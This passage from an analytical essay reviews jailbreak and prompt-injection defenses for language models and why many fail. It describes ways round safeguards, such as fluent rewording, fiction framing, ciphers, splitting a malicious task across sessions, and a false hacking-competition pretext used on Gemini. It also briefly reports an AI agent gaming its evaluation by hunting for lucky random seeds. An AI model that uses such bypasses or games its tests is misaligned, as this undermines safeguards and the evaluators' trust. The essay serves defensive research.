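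A single date also leaves out differences between models. In a controlled comparison from September 2026, *SoK* used two small open models to test several defenses that work while the model is answering. Robustness varied substantially with both the model and the attack, so a defense can fail on one model while it still helps on another.

A published break also doesn't mean that anyone has misused a deployed system. The attack that broke Circuit Breakers after six weeks doesn't work on a hosted chatbot. Jain and colleagues note that some widely used systems, such as Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID, get much of their security from keeping their parameters secret. White-box studies deliberately remove this protection by giving the attacker access to the parameters.

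A deployed defense may also have failed earlier than public reports suggest, because someone can break it without telling anyone. Dropbox's engineers reported the hole they found in OpenAI's filter against repeated tokens, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone found it before them.

### Are defenses failing faster?

Recent papers often give that impression. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes new jailbreaks in its introduction as emerging "almost daily" while defenses stay largely static, but it gives no count to support this.

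*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports tests in which two adaptive attacks defeated both Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta released in 2024, and SafeHarbor, which retrieves safety rules from a stored memory of risks. SafeHarbor came out in 2026 and the tests appeared that September, so it lasted nine months at most. Both papers propose defenses that keep learning from new attacks, so their developers have a reason to emphasize how quickly fixed defenses fail. Meta-SecAlign, a prompt-injection defense, lasted about three months, from July to October 2025.

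Recent delays would look short even if nothing had changed. Suppose every defense is broken within 24 months, with each month equally likely. Defenses from January 2023 have all been broken by now, after an average of about a year. By December 2026, only some defenses from January 2026 will have been broken, all within eleven months and after an average of six. The defenses that last longer are missing from the 2026 average because nobody has broken them yet.

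A fairer comparison would measure the share of each year's defenses that were broken within six months, including those that held in the total. Eight defenses are too few for this, and the table has no obvious trend. Attackers broke Circuit Breakers within six weeks in 2024, while RPO, from the same year, went 20 months without a published adaptive break. Nasr and colleagues then broke both in the same study, which suggests that the difference depended more on who tried to break them than on how strong they were.

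Attacks have more clearly become easier to run. PAIR often needs fewer than 20 queries, according to *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, compared with GCG's 256,000. The cheap adaptive search that Chen and colleagues released in October 2026 costs less than $2.50 per prompt-injection scenario. These figures come from different tasks, so they don't form one trend, but a single researcher can now afford an adaptive test. Cheap attacks don't always break defenses quickly, however. SecPO withstood even the full version of Chen and colleagues' search in most scenarios.

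Automation could shorten the delays, because testing would not depend on an expert taking an interest in the defense. In March 2026, *Claudini* showed that AI agents can improve attack algorithms in a loop without human help. The paper proposes this kind of automated testing as the minimum for evaluating any new defense.

So far the method works only with white-box access to a model. The agents mostly recombined published techniques, and they did much worse without a library of them to start from. In one run, an agent that had run out of real improvements began gaming the evaluation, for instance by searching for lucky random seeds, so somebody still has to check the results. *Claudini* also cites a 2025 benchmark of defenses for image classifiers, in which the best agents succeeded 21% of the time on real defenses but 75% of the time on versions set up like security-contest puzzles. Perhaps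 much of the difficulty in breaking a published defense is understanding somebody else's research code, which agents have since become much better at.

Developers can test their own defenses with the same agents before release. More adaptive breaks would then appear in the paper that introduces the defense, as happened with paraphrasing, and the recorded delay would drop to zero. That would be an improvement, because fewer people would spend a year relying on a defense that developers could have broken in a day of testing.

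## What separates a patch from a method

Here, a patch is a defense that stops known attacks by relying on a trait that attackers can easily drop, and a method is one that stops a whole class of attacks, including new ones designed to beat it. Nobody knows how long a defense will last until somebody breaks it, and that depends partly on who tries. Developers have to choose a defense before then, and several questions can help them tell a patch from a method.

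### What the attack needs

A customer who wants the cinema's chatbot to reveal an ending can ask in any words at all, but the ending has to come out in the answer. A filter that looks for suspicious wording in the question relies on something the customer can change for free. A filter that checks the answer for the ending relies on something the customer needs. (Even this filter can fail if it looks for too narrow a version of the ending. The customer could ask for it in Welsh, or work out who survives through a series of yes-or-no questions.)

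Researchers have often mistaken a trait that attacks happen to have for one that they need. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors of altered images and concluded that the properties people had believed intrinsic to such images were not. Detectors that monitor a model's internal activity are no safer. *Revisiting JBShield* describes earlier attacks on them, in which the attackers searched for inputs that produced a harmful answer while keeping this activity indistinguishable from the activity on harmless prompts.

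A quick way to check a defense is to look for an existing attack that works without the trait the defense relies on. People had been sharing jailbreaks in ordinary English since 2022, so when perplexity filters appeared in 2023, it was already clear that a jailbreak didn't need gibberish.

Some defenses against prompt injection use code outside the model to limit what an AI agent can do, whatever the attack looks like. In a small preliminary test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the attack success rate against one such defense stayed at 2.6% under an adaptive attack. This approach is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because the harm is usually in the text of the answer.

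### What the defense promises

A developer should also state which attackers the defense is supposed to stop. This statement, called the threat model, covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defense. Without it, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

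The same rule limits what counts as a break. If a defense claims to stop only small changes to an image, a large change that gets through is useful to know about but doesn't refute the claim. By this standard, PAIR didn't break Alon and Kamfonas's perplexity classifier, because they claimed success only against machine-made suffixes.

Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a defense isn't robust if even one adaptive attack in their framework defeats it, and the framework includes human attackers. The two standards lead to the same verdict on a defense that claims to stop every jailbreak, but not on one with a narrow, honest claim. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) falls in between. It retests several defenses with fluent attacks aimed at the quantity each defense computes, and describes these tests as harder than the original ones, not as corrections of them.

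Pratap and colleagues want developers to publish the assumption behind each defense in a form that others can test. In the audit they recommend, the auditor first writes down the assumption, or reconstructs it if the original paper doesn't state it. The auditor then does the arithmetic. For example, a unanimous vote of five altered copies can't establish, at the usual 95% confidence level, that most such copies would be safe; that takes at least six. After that, the auditor runs attacks, including at least one that spreads over several turns, and checks whether the defense ever makes the model less safe.

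If the defense has a mathematical guarantee, the developer should find out who controls its assumptions. SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only if the attack is k-unstable, and the attacker chooses the attack. Encryption is also secure only if breaking it would take more computation than anybody has, but an attacker can't change that by sending a different message.

Nasr and colleagues accept defenses that rely on attacks needing too much computation, provided the amount is beyond current technology and the defense doesn't merely slow the attack. Athalye and colleagues had made the same point about images in 2018. They argued that if an attack takes one second on one defense and ten on another, and both are otherwise equally robust, the extra time doesn't make the second defense more robust.

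### How people tested it

Carlini and colleagues warn against running existing attacks with their default settings, because those attacks were tuned to earlier defenses, and against testing a defense only with the attacks used to train it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes testing with attacks that the developer held back, which measures whether the defense generalizes, from letting attackers adapt to the defense, which measures whether it has changed which attacks are possible.

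A defense can pass one and fail the other. SmoothLLM withstood its developers' adaptive version of GCG but did much worse against PAIR.

Researchers disagree about whether to test with attackers who don't know about the defense. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for it. Carlini and Wagner had included such attackers in 2017, but only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and they later regretted not making this clear. In 2026, Pratap and colleagues deliberately used unaware attackers, and so did *Beyond AUROC*, a study of detectors that monitor a model's internal activity. Its stated aim is to find out whether detectors consistently cover known jailbreak families before attackers adapt to them.

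The disagreement mostly disappears if readers use old jailbreaks from Reddit only to rule defenses out. If a defense fails against them, an adaptive test would add little, but a defense that stops them might still fail against the first person who studies it.

### Whether the design can be public

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy steals it and learns how it works (*Increased security through open source*, 2008). People now call this Kerckhoffs's principle.

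The principle allows some secrets, such as the key to a cipher. Carlini and colleagues give two conditions for a legitimate secret: the defender can easily replace it after a leak, and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers meet both conditions, so SmoothLLM's whole program can be public while the typos it adds still differ for every prompt. A blocklist fails both because every refusal reveals something about the list, and replacing its words would change what it blocks.

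Not everyone accepts the principle in its strict form. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes it. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* argues that unskilled attackers rely on ready-made scripts, and nobody will have written one for a defense that only one company uses. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that hiding a design can help but objects to making secrecy the main protection.

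Boreiko and colleagues' results fit this milder view, since an attacker who prepared for the wrong perplexity filter would have lost time. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that secrecy keeps outsiders from testing a defense properly. A developer can get most of the benefit of both secrecy and outside testing by testing the defense against people who have read the design, and then not advertising which version is in use.

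### Six defenses compared

The table gives the answers to these questions for the defenses covered so far. The attack success rates in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defenses.

| Defense | Trait it relies on, and how attackers avoid it | Stated scope | Guarantee | Original tests | Once attackers know or adapt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist | Listed words; reword | Rarely any | None | Rarely published | Users replace the blocked word |
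| Perplexity filter | Unpredictable text; write fluently | Machine-made suffixes | None | Weak adaptive GCG; human-written jailbreaks | PRS 82%, against 89% with no filter |
| Paraphrasing | Exact wording; put the attack in the meaning | Mainly gray-box attackers | None | GCG; one white-box demonstration | PAIR 70%, against 76% with no defense |
| Retokenization | Particular token splits; half of the GCG suffixes survived unchanged on two models | Mainly gray-box attackers | None | GCG; one weak adaptive attack | No strong test |
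| SmoothLLM | Fragility to typos; use ordinary language | Designed for suffixes | Assumes a k-unstable attack | Adaptive GCG; fixed PAIR prompts | PAIR 60% on Vicuna |
| Training on fixed attacks | Whatever the examples share; try something new | Usually one threat, such as prompt injection | None | Mostly fixed attacks | 96% for Meta-SecAlign, against 2% reported |

All six defenses are patches because each relies on something attackers can avoid, but some are better than others. SmoothLLM has a precise premise that other people could measure. Paraphrasing forces an attack to work in different words, which stops most gibberish attacks and gives a little protection even against adaptive PAIR.

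Nobody had the numbers in the last column when the defenses were new, but the traits and the premise were visible from the start. In the August 2026 audit, the failures mostly matched the predictions that Pratap and colleagues had written down beforehand. Several of the weaknesses were already public, so these predictions weren't quite forecasts, but the match suggests that a careful reader of the original papers could have predicted most of the failures.

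### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

A detector that seems too good is also suspect for a mathematical reason. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that being allowed to reject suspicious pictures, instead of having to label every one, makes an image classifier's job easier by less than it seems. Rejecting a picture looks easier because the detector doesn't have to work out what the picture showed before somebody altered it.

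A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ around a picture $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

Suppose an attacker changes $x$ into $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. The classifier first runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for a picture $x'$ that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search can't come up empty, because the original $x$ is in range and the detector accepts it. The label it finds must also be right, because

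$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

and the detector never gives a wrong label within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, which is why a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, you can turn a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any picture that has a differently labeled neighbor within $\epsilon/2$. The two tasks are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two and the computing time.

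Computing time is a large exception, because the search would normally be too slow to be practical. Tramèr offers the result as a check on published claims, not as a way to build classifiers. But the construction needs no additional training data, and some evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Readers should therefore doubt a surprising claim about a detector as much as they would the matching claim about a classifier.

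He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's reported results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack, when the best known classifier reached 30% for changes of the same size. The main cause was again that most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks and concluded that they could detect all attacks.

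The proof only partly applies to text. It requires a measure of distance in which two steps never take you farther than the sum of their lengths. The number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced meets this requirement, but the length of the single stretch of text that an attacker rewrites does not. Changing the first word of a prompt and then the last takes two one-word steps, yet the stretch that covers both changes is the whole prompt. Tramèr notes the same problem for stickers on images. The proof also requires the correct label to stay the same within the chosen distance, and in text, changing a word or two can make a harmless request harmful.

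The bigger obstacle is that a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to an original input. Rando and colleagues explain that an altered picture of a cat is interesting only because it still looks like a cat, so image researchers had a reason to limit the change. A language model should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt, so an attacker can use any prompt at all. Tramèr's theorem therefore doesn't apply to role-play prompts.

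Some researchers think jailbreaks are easier to stop because the defense only has to prevent certain outputs, not recover a correct label. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, including as answers to a series of innocent questions.

For text, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filters on prompts and filters on answers both face severe computational barriers. Unlike Tramèr's proof, this one takes computing time into account. Results of this type are about the hardest cases, so they don't imply that everyday jailbreaks are hard to catch.

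Jailbreak researchers can still borrow Tramèr's habit of asking what else would be true if a defense worked as well as reported. For example, a small filter that caught every disguised harmful request would have succeeded where the safety training of much larger models has failed. That is possible, but the claim needs more evidence than a good score on recorded attacks.

### Is every defense specific?

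One objection to this distinction is that every defense works only against some attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some limit on the attacker is necessary, because an attacker with no limits could alter the model's weights. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* cites two broad comparisons, one with 19 attacks and 9 defenses and the other with 9 of each, and neither found a defense that was best against every attack.

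Adversarial training for image classifiers is the hardest defense to classify as a patch or a method. Tramèr calls it the only empirical defense against adversarial examples that has stood the test of time, which gives it the strongest claim in the field to being a method. But it protects only against the kind of change used in training, typically a tiny change to each pixel. Training on pixel changes doesn't cover rotations of the picture, much as a perplexity filter doesn't cover attacks written in fluent English.

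One difference is how well each defense handles the attacks it was built for. Adversarial training keeps a good part of its protection even when attackers know everything about the model and search for the worst small change to the input. The perplexity filter did badly even against suffixes once attackers adapted PRS to it.

But performance within a stated scope can't show whether a defense is a patch or a method, because developers choose the scope. A correctly written blocklist stops every prompt that contains a listed string, yet it is worthless against jailbreaks because attackers lose nothing by leaving those strings out. Erase-and-check is a more respectable example because its proof covers every short suffix, but a jailbreaker can tell the model a story instead of adding a suffix.

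The objection is therefore right that the difference is one of degree. Defenses vary in how much an attacker loses by switching to an attack they don't cover. Somebody who needs an altered picture to look untouched can't freely switch to large changes, so a defense against small ones is valuable. But hardly any jailbreaker needs a gibberish suffix, so most lose little by switching to another attack when a defense blocks it.

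Rando and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw such a boundary for jailbreaks. They see "little hope" of building defenses for language models on principled foundations, because nobody can formally define a harmful answer or meaningfully limit the prompts. They class random changes to prompts, external detectors and training on known attacks as ad hoc. For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with exact definitions. Carlini and Tramèr, two of the paper's four authors, helped set the standards for image defenses and now think that language-model defenses can't properly meet them.

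This seems too pessimistic as a guide for developers, who have to choose between imperfect defenses. Two ad hoc defenses can differ greatly in how hard they are to get around. But it is a fair warning against treating any set of questions as proof that a defense works. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" because a useless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses they knew did not.

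### When patching is the procedure

A single patch may be weak, but the ability to produce a new one quickly after every attack may be a better defense. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Rapid Response* with six jailbreak strategies. They used a language model to generate about 1,000 similar prompts from one successful example of each strategy, then updated the defense with those prompts. With a fine-tuned classifier, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants the classifier hadn't been trained on.

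Another type of patch, automatically written text patterns that act as a more flexible blocklist, also worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the variants. Peng and colleagues designed the variants themselves to imitate attackers who adapt, so the test measured generalization, but nobody was trying to beat the updated classifier. The same caution applies to *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other and reports a 100% defense rate against attack methods absent from training.

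Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when a cycle of discovery and repair is enough. They assume that every attack that still works has at least some fixed chance $p$ of discovery in each round, that the developer's repairs succeed, and that later updates never undo them. If there are $N$ possible attacks, the chance that any of them still works after $t$ rounds is at most

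$$N(1-p)^t.$$

If there are 1,000 attacks and each has a 1% chance of being found per round, the chance that at least one remains unfound after 1,000 rounds is about 4%, so under these conditions a series of patches does amount to a method.

Testing takes far fewer rounds when each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose testers find one of the 1,000 attacks at random in each round. If each repair stops only that attack, fixing everything takes about 7,500 rounds on average, because the testers keep finding attacks that are already fixed. If the attacks form ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29. In computer security terms, the first kind of repair blocks an exploit and the second fixes a vulnerability.

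*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) tested family-wide repairs for AI agents. Each repair targeted the condition that made a family of attacks possible, for example by checking authorization before a privileged action. In tests that replayed recorded attacks, the repairs lowered the attack success rate by an average of 36 points across seven families. They helped least when the attacker presented the harmful task as fiction or faked a trusted source. Fiction is one of the oldest jailbreak techniques, and developers can't fix it by adding a single missing check.

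The theory's assumptions are hard to meet for jailbreaks in general. An attacker can keep a prompt private, further training can weaken earlier protection, and the set of possible attacks grows whenever a model accepts longer conversations or gains a new tool. Majumdar and Chavan show that if this set grows forever, the developer can eventually stop each particular attack while at every moment some other attack still works. They also point out that when the developer learns of an attack from a real incident, the fix can prevent a repeat but not the original harm.

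## What attack-specific defenses are still worth

A defense that a determined attacker can get around may still be worth running if it has few downsides and many attackers aren't determined. The best evidence for this is in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which reports tests of seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B. In one test, the researchers pasted the same ready-made suffix after each of 100 harmful requests. This worked 32% of the time with no defense and never with a windowed perplexity filter, which blocked all 100 prompts. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts with or without the filter, so honest users were no worse off in this test.

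The same filter blocked none of the prompts that a search had assembled from fluent sentences. Their attack success rate (ASR) was 72% with the filter and 74% with no defense. The filter therefore helped only against copied gibberish, which newer models may already resist. GCG failed on all 50 requests when Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran it on Llama 3.1 8B with no defense. On a model like this, a perplexity filter may mostly block prompts that the model would have refused anyway.

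### Computing cost and secrecy

Jain and colleagues made a broader case for imperfect defenses in 2023. They argued that limiting an attacker to small changes, as image researchers do, makes little sense for text because nobody inspects prompts by eye. They proposed limiting the number of model evaluations instead, and treating a defense as valuable if it greatly increases the number an attack needs.

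The other half of their argument is about secrecy. An attacker usually can't examine a hosted chatbot's filter or paraphraser, so has to develop the attack on a stand-in and then get it to work on the real system. Jain and colleagues didn't know how often this would succeed. They also asked whether anyone could prove that attacking a given gray-box defense takes some minimum amount of computation. Such a proof would turn a practical obstacle into a guarantee, but none of the defenses described here has one.

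As Nasr and colleagues replied in 2025, a few days of GPU time isn't real security. An attacker can simply rent it.

The two groups were partly answering different questions. Jain and colleagues asked which defenses would help a company against realistic attackers, while Nasr and colleagues asked which defenses deserve to be called robust.

The computing argument also doesn't apply to a person who types a convincing excuse instead of running a search. Keeping the defense secret has worked somewhat better, since suffixes tuned to one perplexity filter can fail against another. But contestants in the 2025 study beat defenses without being told which ones they faced.

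### False alarms in a million prompts

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. The table compares two filters, one with the false positive rate of the 2023 windowed filter and the other with that of the later word-pair filter, under the generous assumption that both catch every attack.

| | 8.9% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms per day | About 89,000 | About 1,000 |
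| Attacks among flagged prompts | 1 in 891 | 1 in 11 |
| Staff time at one minute per flag | 1,485 hours | 18 hours |

If 90 of the 100 attacks are in ordinary language and get through, only one in 8,900 flags from the first filter is for an attack, and one in 101 from the second.

A service can't block flagged prompts if 8.9% of harmless ones are flagged, but it might accept blocking at 0.1%, especially if the refusal invites people to reword their prompt. Even then, the thousand people affected won't be a random sample. The word-pair filter rejected over two-thirds of requests in Finnish, so a chatbot could hardly work for some users even when the average rate is low.

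A second check makes the higher rate much more tolerable. SmoothLLM with ten copies needs ten answers per prompt, but running it only on the 9% of prompts that the first filter flags lowers the average to 1.8. If it gives bad answers to one in ten of the harmless prompts flagged, about 8,900 people a day get a bad answer, compared with 89,000 who would get no answer if every flagged prompt were blocked. With the 0.1% filter, the second check adds less than 1% to the computation and spoils about 100 answers a day.

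Jain and colleagues also suggested that the developer could let flagged prompts through and log them. Say the million prompts come from 50,000 accounts that send 20 each, and staff review any account with at least three flags in a day. If false alarms occur at random, the 8.9% filter sends staff about 13,000 innocent accounts a day, while the 0.1% filter sends fewer than two a month. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts, because someone who pastes in program code today will probably do so again tomorrow. Even so, a filter with a low false positive rate can be useful for finding accounts to review, and an innocent user loses nothing if the reviewer closes the case.

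### What misusers try

In January 2025, Google reported on how hackers had misused its chatbot Gemini. According to Computer Weekly, Google found a "handful" of low-effort attempts that used publicly known jailbreak prompts. One state-backed group copied such prompts into Gemini and added basic coding instructions. Gemini wrote a short conversion program but refused to write the same program in another language. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* adds that the hackers found no novel techniques. A blocklist of circulating prompts could stop attempts like these.

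Later cases are harder for a filter to catch. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a group linked to China that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. Gemini refused. The group then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful answers, and kept using the same excuse. Google noted that the prompts would have been harmless coming from a real contestant, so a filter couldn't have identified the attack from their wording alone. Keeping the defense secret wouldn't have helped much either, because the group changed its story after one refusal.

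Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who told Gemini to act as a senior security expert. It also describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts, a pattern that account logs should reveal. Google disables accounts it finds misusing Gemini, but some attackers now register new ones automatically, so losing an account disrupts them less than it used to.

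Companies can report only the misuse they detect, which may make attackers look clumsier than they are. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, instead analyzed prompt logs that the security company Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' own machines. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reports that the attackers got past safeguards by claiming ownership, presumably of the systems they were targeting, and by dividing a malicious task among several sessions. A filter that checks one prompt at a time is unlikely to catch a divided task, since each part may be harmless.

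Skilled attackers still find strange-looking text useful, and a perplexity filter might flag some of it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the request and the answer. The researchers chose the 28 to cover a range of techniques, so that count isn't an estimate of how common ciphers are.

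Most people who try to get around a refusal are probably not criminals. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots every week. About a quarter had tried to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give, often out of curiosity or for fun. That is a broad definition of jailbreaking, and the survey dates from mid-2024. Still, if a service banned everyone whose prompts looked like jailbreaks, it would mostly ban curious customers. A prompt flagged as a jailbreak is instead a reason to review the account's other activity.

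### What defenses add to a modern model

Mia and colleagues' September 2026 paper organizes and compares existing work, sorting 116 attacks and 63 defenses into categories. They then tested 16 defenses on two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, each running as part of an AI agent, to measure what a defense adds to the refusals a model already has.

Attack-specific defenses were worth very little against plain harmful requests, because Qwen answered only 3.7% of them without a defense and Llama only 2.5%. Mia and colleagues also ran nine jailbreak attacks on Llama, using 50 requests for each. Without a defense, the attack success rate was 76% for AutoDAN, 62% for CodeChameleon (which disguises requests as code), 42% for DeepInception (which buries them in nested fiction), 40% for both TAP and a cipher attack, and 22% for both PAIR and a set of techniques from Wei and colleagues.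 It was 2% for ICA, which puts examples of harmful answers in the prompt, and 0% for GCG.

The table gives some of the results for Llama. Self-Reminder adds safety instructions to the prompt, and SafeProbing checks the model's own signals of danger while it writes the answer.

| Defense | Average ASR, nine attacks | Plain harmful requests answered | Harmless prompts refused | Seconds per response |
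| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.0% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 13.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.7% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 41.5 |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 15.5 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 2.0% | 22.0% | 14.7 |
| RPO | 10.0% | 6.5% | 57.2% | 149.7 |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 59.3 |
| Erase-and-check | 21.1% | 0.0% | 46.8% | 19.2 |

Paraphrasing did far better here than in earlier tests against attacks in ordinary language, probably because it damaged the prompts. Llama refused a third of the harmless prompts, and its answer-quality score fell from 68% to 36%.

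Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM also made both models answer more of the plain harmful requests. On Qwen, the share answered rose from 3.7% to 10.4% with paraphrasing and to 11.5% with SmoothLLM. The numbers of requests are small, but the share rose in all four comparisons, which fits earlier signs that altering a prompt can weaken a model's refusals. A developer can avoid most of this risk by altering only flagged prompts.

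SmoothLLM had the worst delay on Qwen, raising the response time from 72 seconds to 825. SafeProbing was the best bargain on Llama, but on Qwen it doubled the response time and raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 2.4% to 7.6%. (XSTest, the source of the harmless prompts, deliberately includes questions that sound dangerous, so everyday refusal rates should be lower.)

Two of the 16 defenses, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, blocked every plain harmful request, but they also refused every harmless prompt on both models. Prompt Guard probably had a badly chosen setting, because Nasr and colleagues found that Meta's PromptGuard, a detector with nearly the same name, barely stopped even fixed attacks.

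Mia and colleagues also combined security, usefulness and speed into one score. The undefended model came third of 17 on Qwen and second on Llama. This ranking understates the defenses' value because it measures security with plain harmful requests, which leave a jailbreak defense almost nothing to prevent. Several defenses helped a good deal against the nine attacks. Still, the ranking may be about right for a service whose users rarely attempt jailbreaks.

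### Do layers fail together?

One common argument for weak defenses is that several of them together make a strong one. If two layers each let through 20% of attacks and fail independently, only 4% get past both. In general, if the layers let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same prompts and their failures have correlation $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

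With a correlation of 0.6, the 4% becomes 13.6%. With a correlation of 1, it is 20%, and the second layer adds nothing.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested whether seven safeguards shared weaknesses by attacking each one separately and comparing which harmful requests succeeded. Excluding the strongest safeguard, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack with no defense had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others whatever the defense. The tests therefore gave no evidence that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond this general difference between requests, but they didn't support treating the safeguards as independent either.

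The researchers then attacked the layers in combination. Six layers combined, excluding the strongest one, had an attack success rate of 57%, compared with 65% for the best single layer among the six. Counting only the requests that had beaten every layer separately gave an estimate of 47%, so a developer who tested the layers only one at a time would have overestimated how well the combination worked.

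The seventh layer was a guard model, an eight-billion-parameter classifier that checks prompts and answers. On its own, it cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Adding the other six layers lowered the rate to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 26 for the guard alone. No layer on its own had refused 23 of those 83. Some layers change the prompt or the instructions, and the combined changes caused these extra refusals.

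The guard let through 3% of one kind of attack, but 19% when a second language model wrote and revised the prompts, even though this attack had a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget.

Nasr and colleagues likewise found that stacking detectors doesn't fix their underlying weakness, though they still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defense because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Developers should judge each layer by what it adds to the existing system. In the Vicuna tests, the perplexity filter stopped copied suffixes without affecting honest users. A system prompt that encouraged refusals cut the ASR of those suffixes from 32% to 13%, but it also raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 8 to 39 and did nothing against fluent attacks.

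### What outlasted the defenses

Jain and colleagues offered their defenses only as baselines, and researchers still use them that way. Perplexity filters, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM appear beside newer methods in several of the 2026 comparisons. This gives new defenses a minimum to beat and makes results from different papers slightly easier to compare. Because these baselines are weak, a new defense's failure to beat them is more informative than its success.

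Perplexity filters also changed how researchers study attacks. Boreiko and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it passes the filter. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* instead makes its attacks fluent by building them from 30 ready-made sentences. It doesn't reward low perplexity in the search, because that would have optimized the attack against one of the filters being tested.

The failures of these defenses also helped make adaptive testing the expected standard again. Nasr and colleagues argue that an experiment can never prove a defense robust. It can only show that a serious attempt failed to break the defense, so the value of the evidence depends on how strong the attempt was. The Vicuna tests followed this advice by starting each search from prompts that already worked on the undefended model and adapting them to the defense. Practice is still uneven, and Mia and colleagues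 list attackers who adapt to the defenses they observe as a subject for future research. Nasr and colleagues also warn developers against building defenses specifically to stop the 2025 attacks, since those defenses could fail against later attacks.
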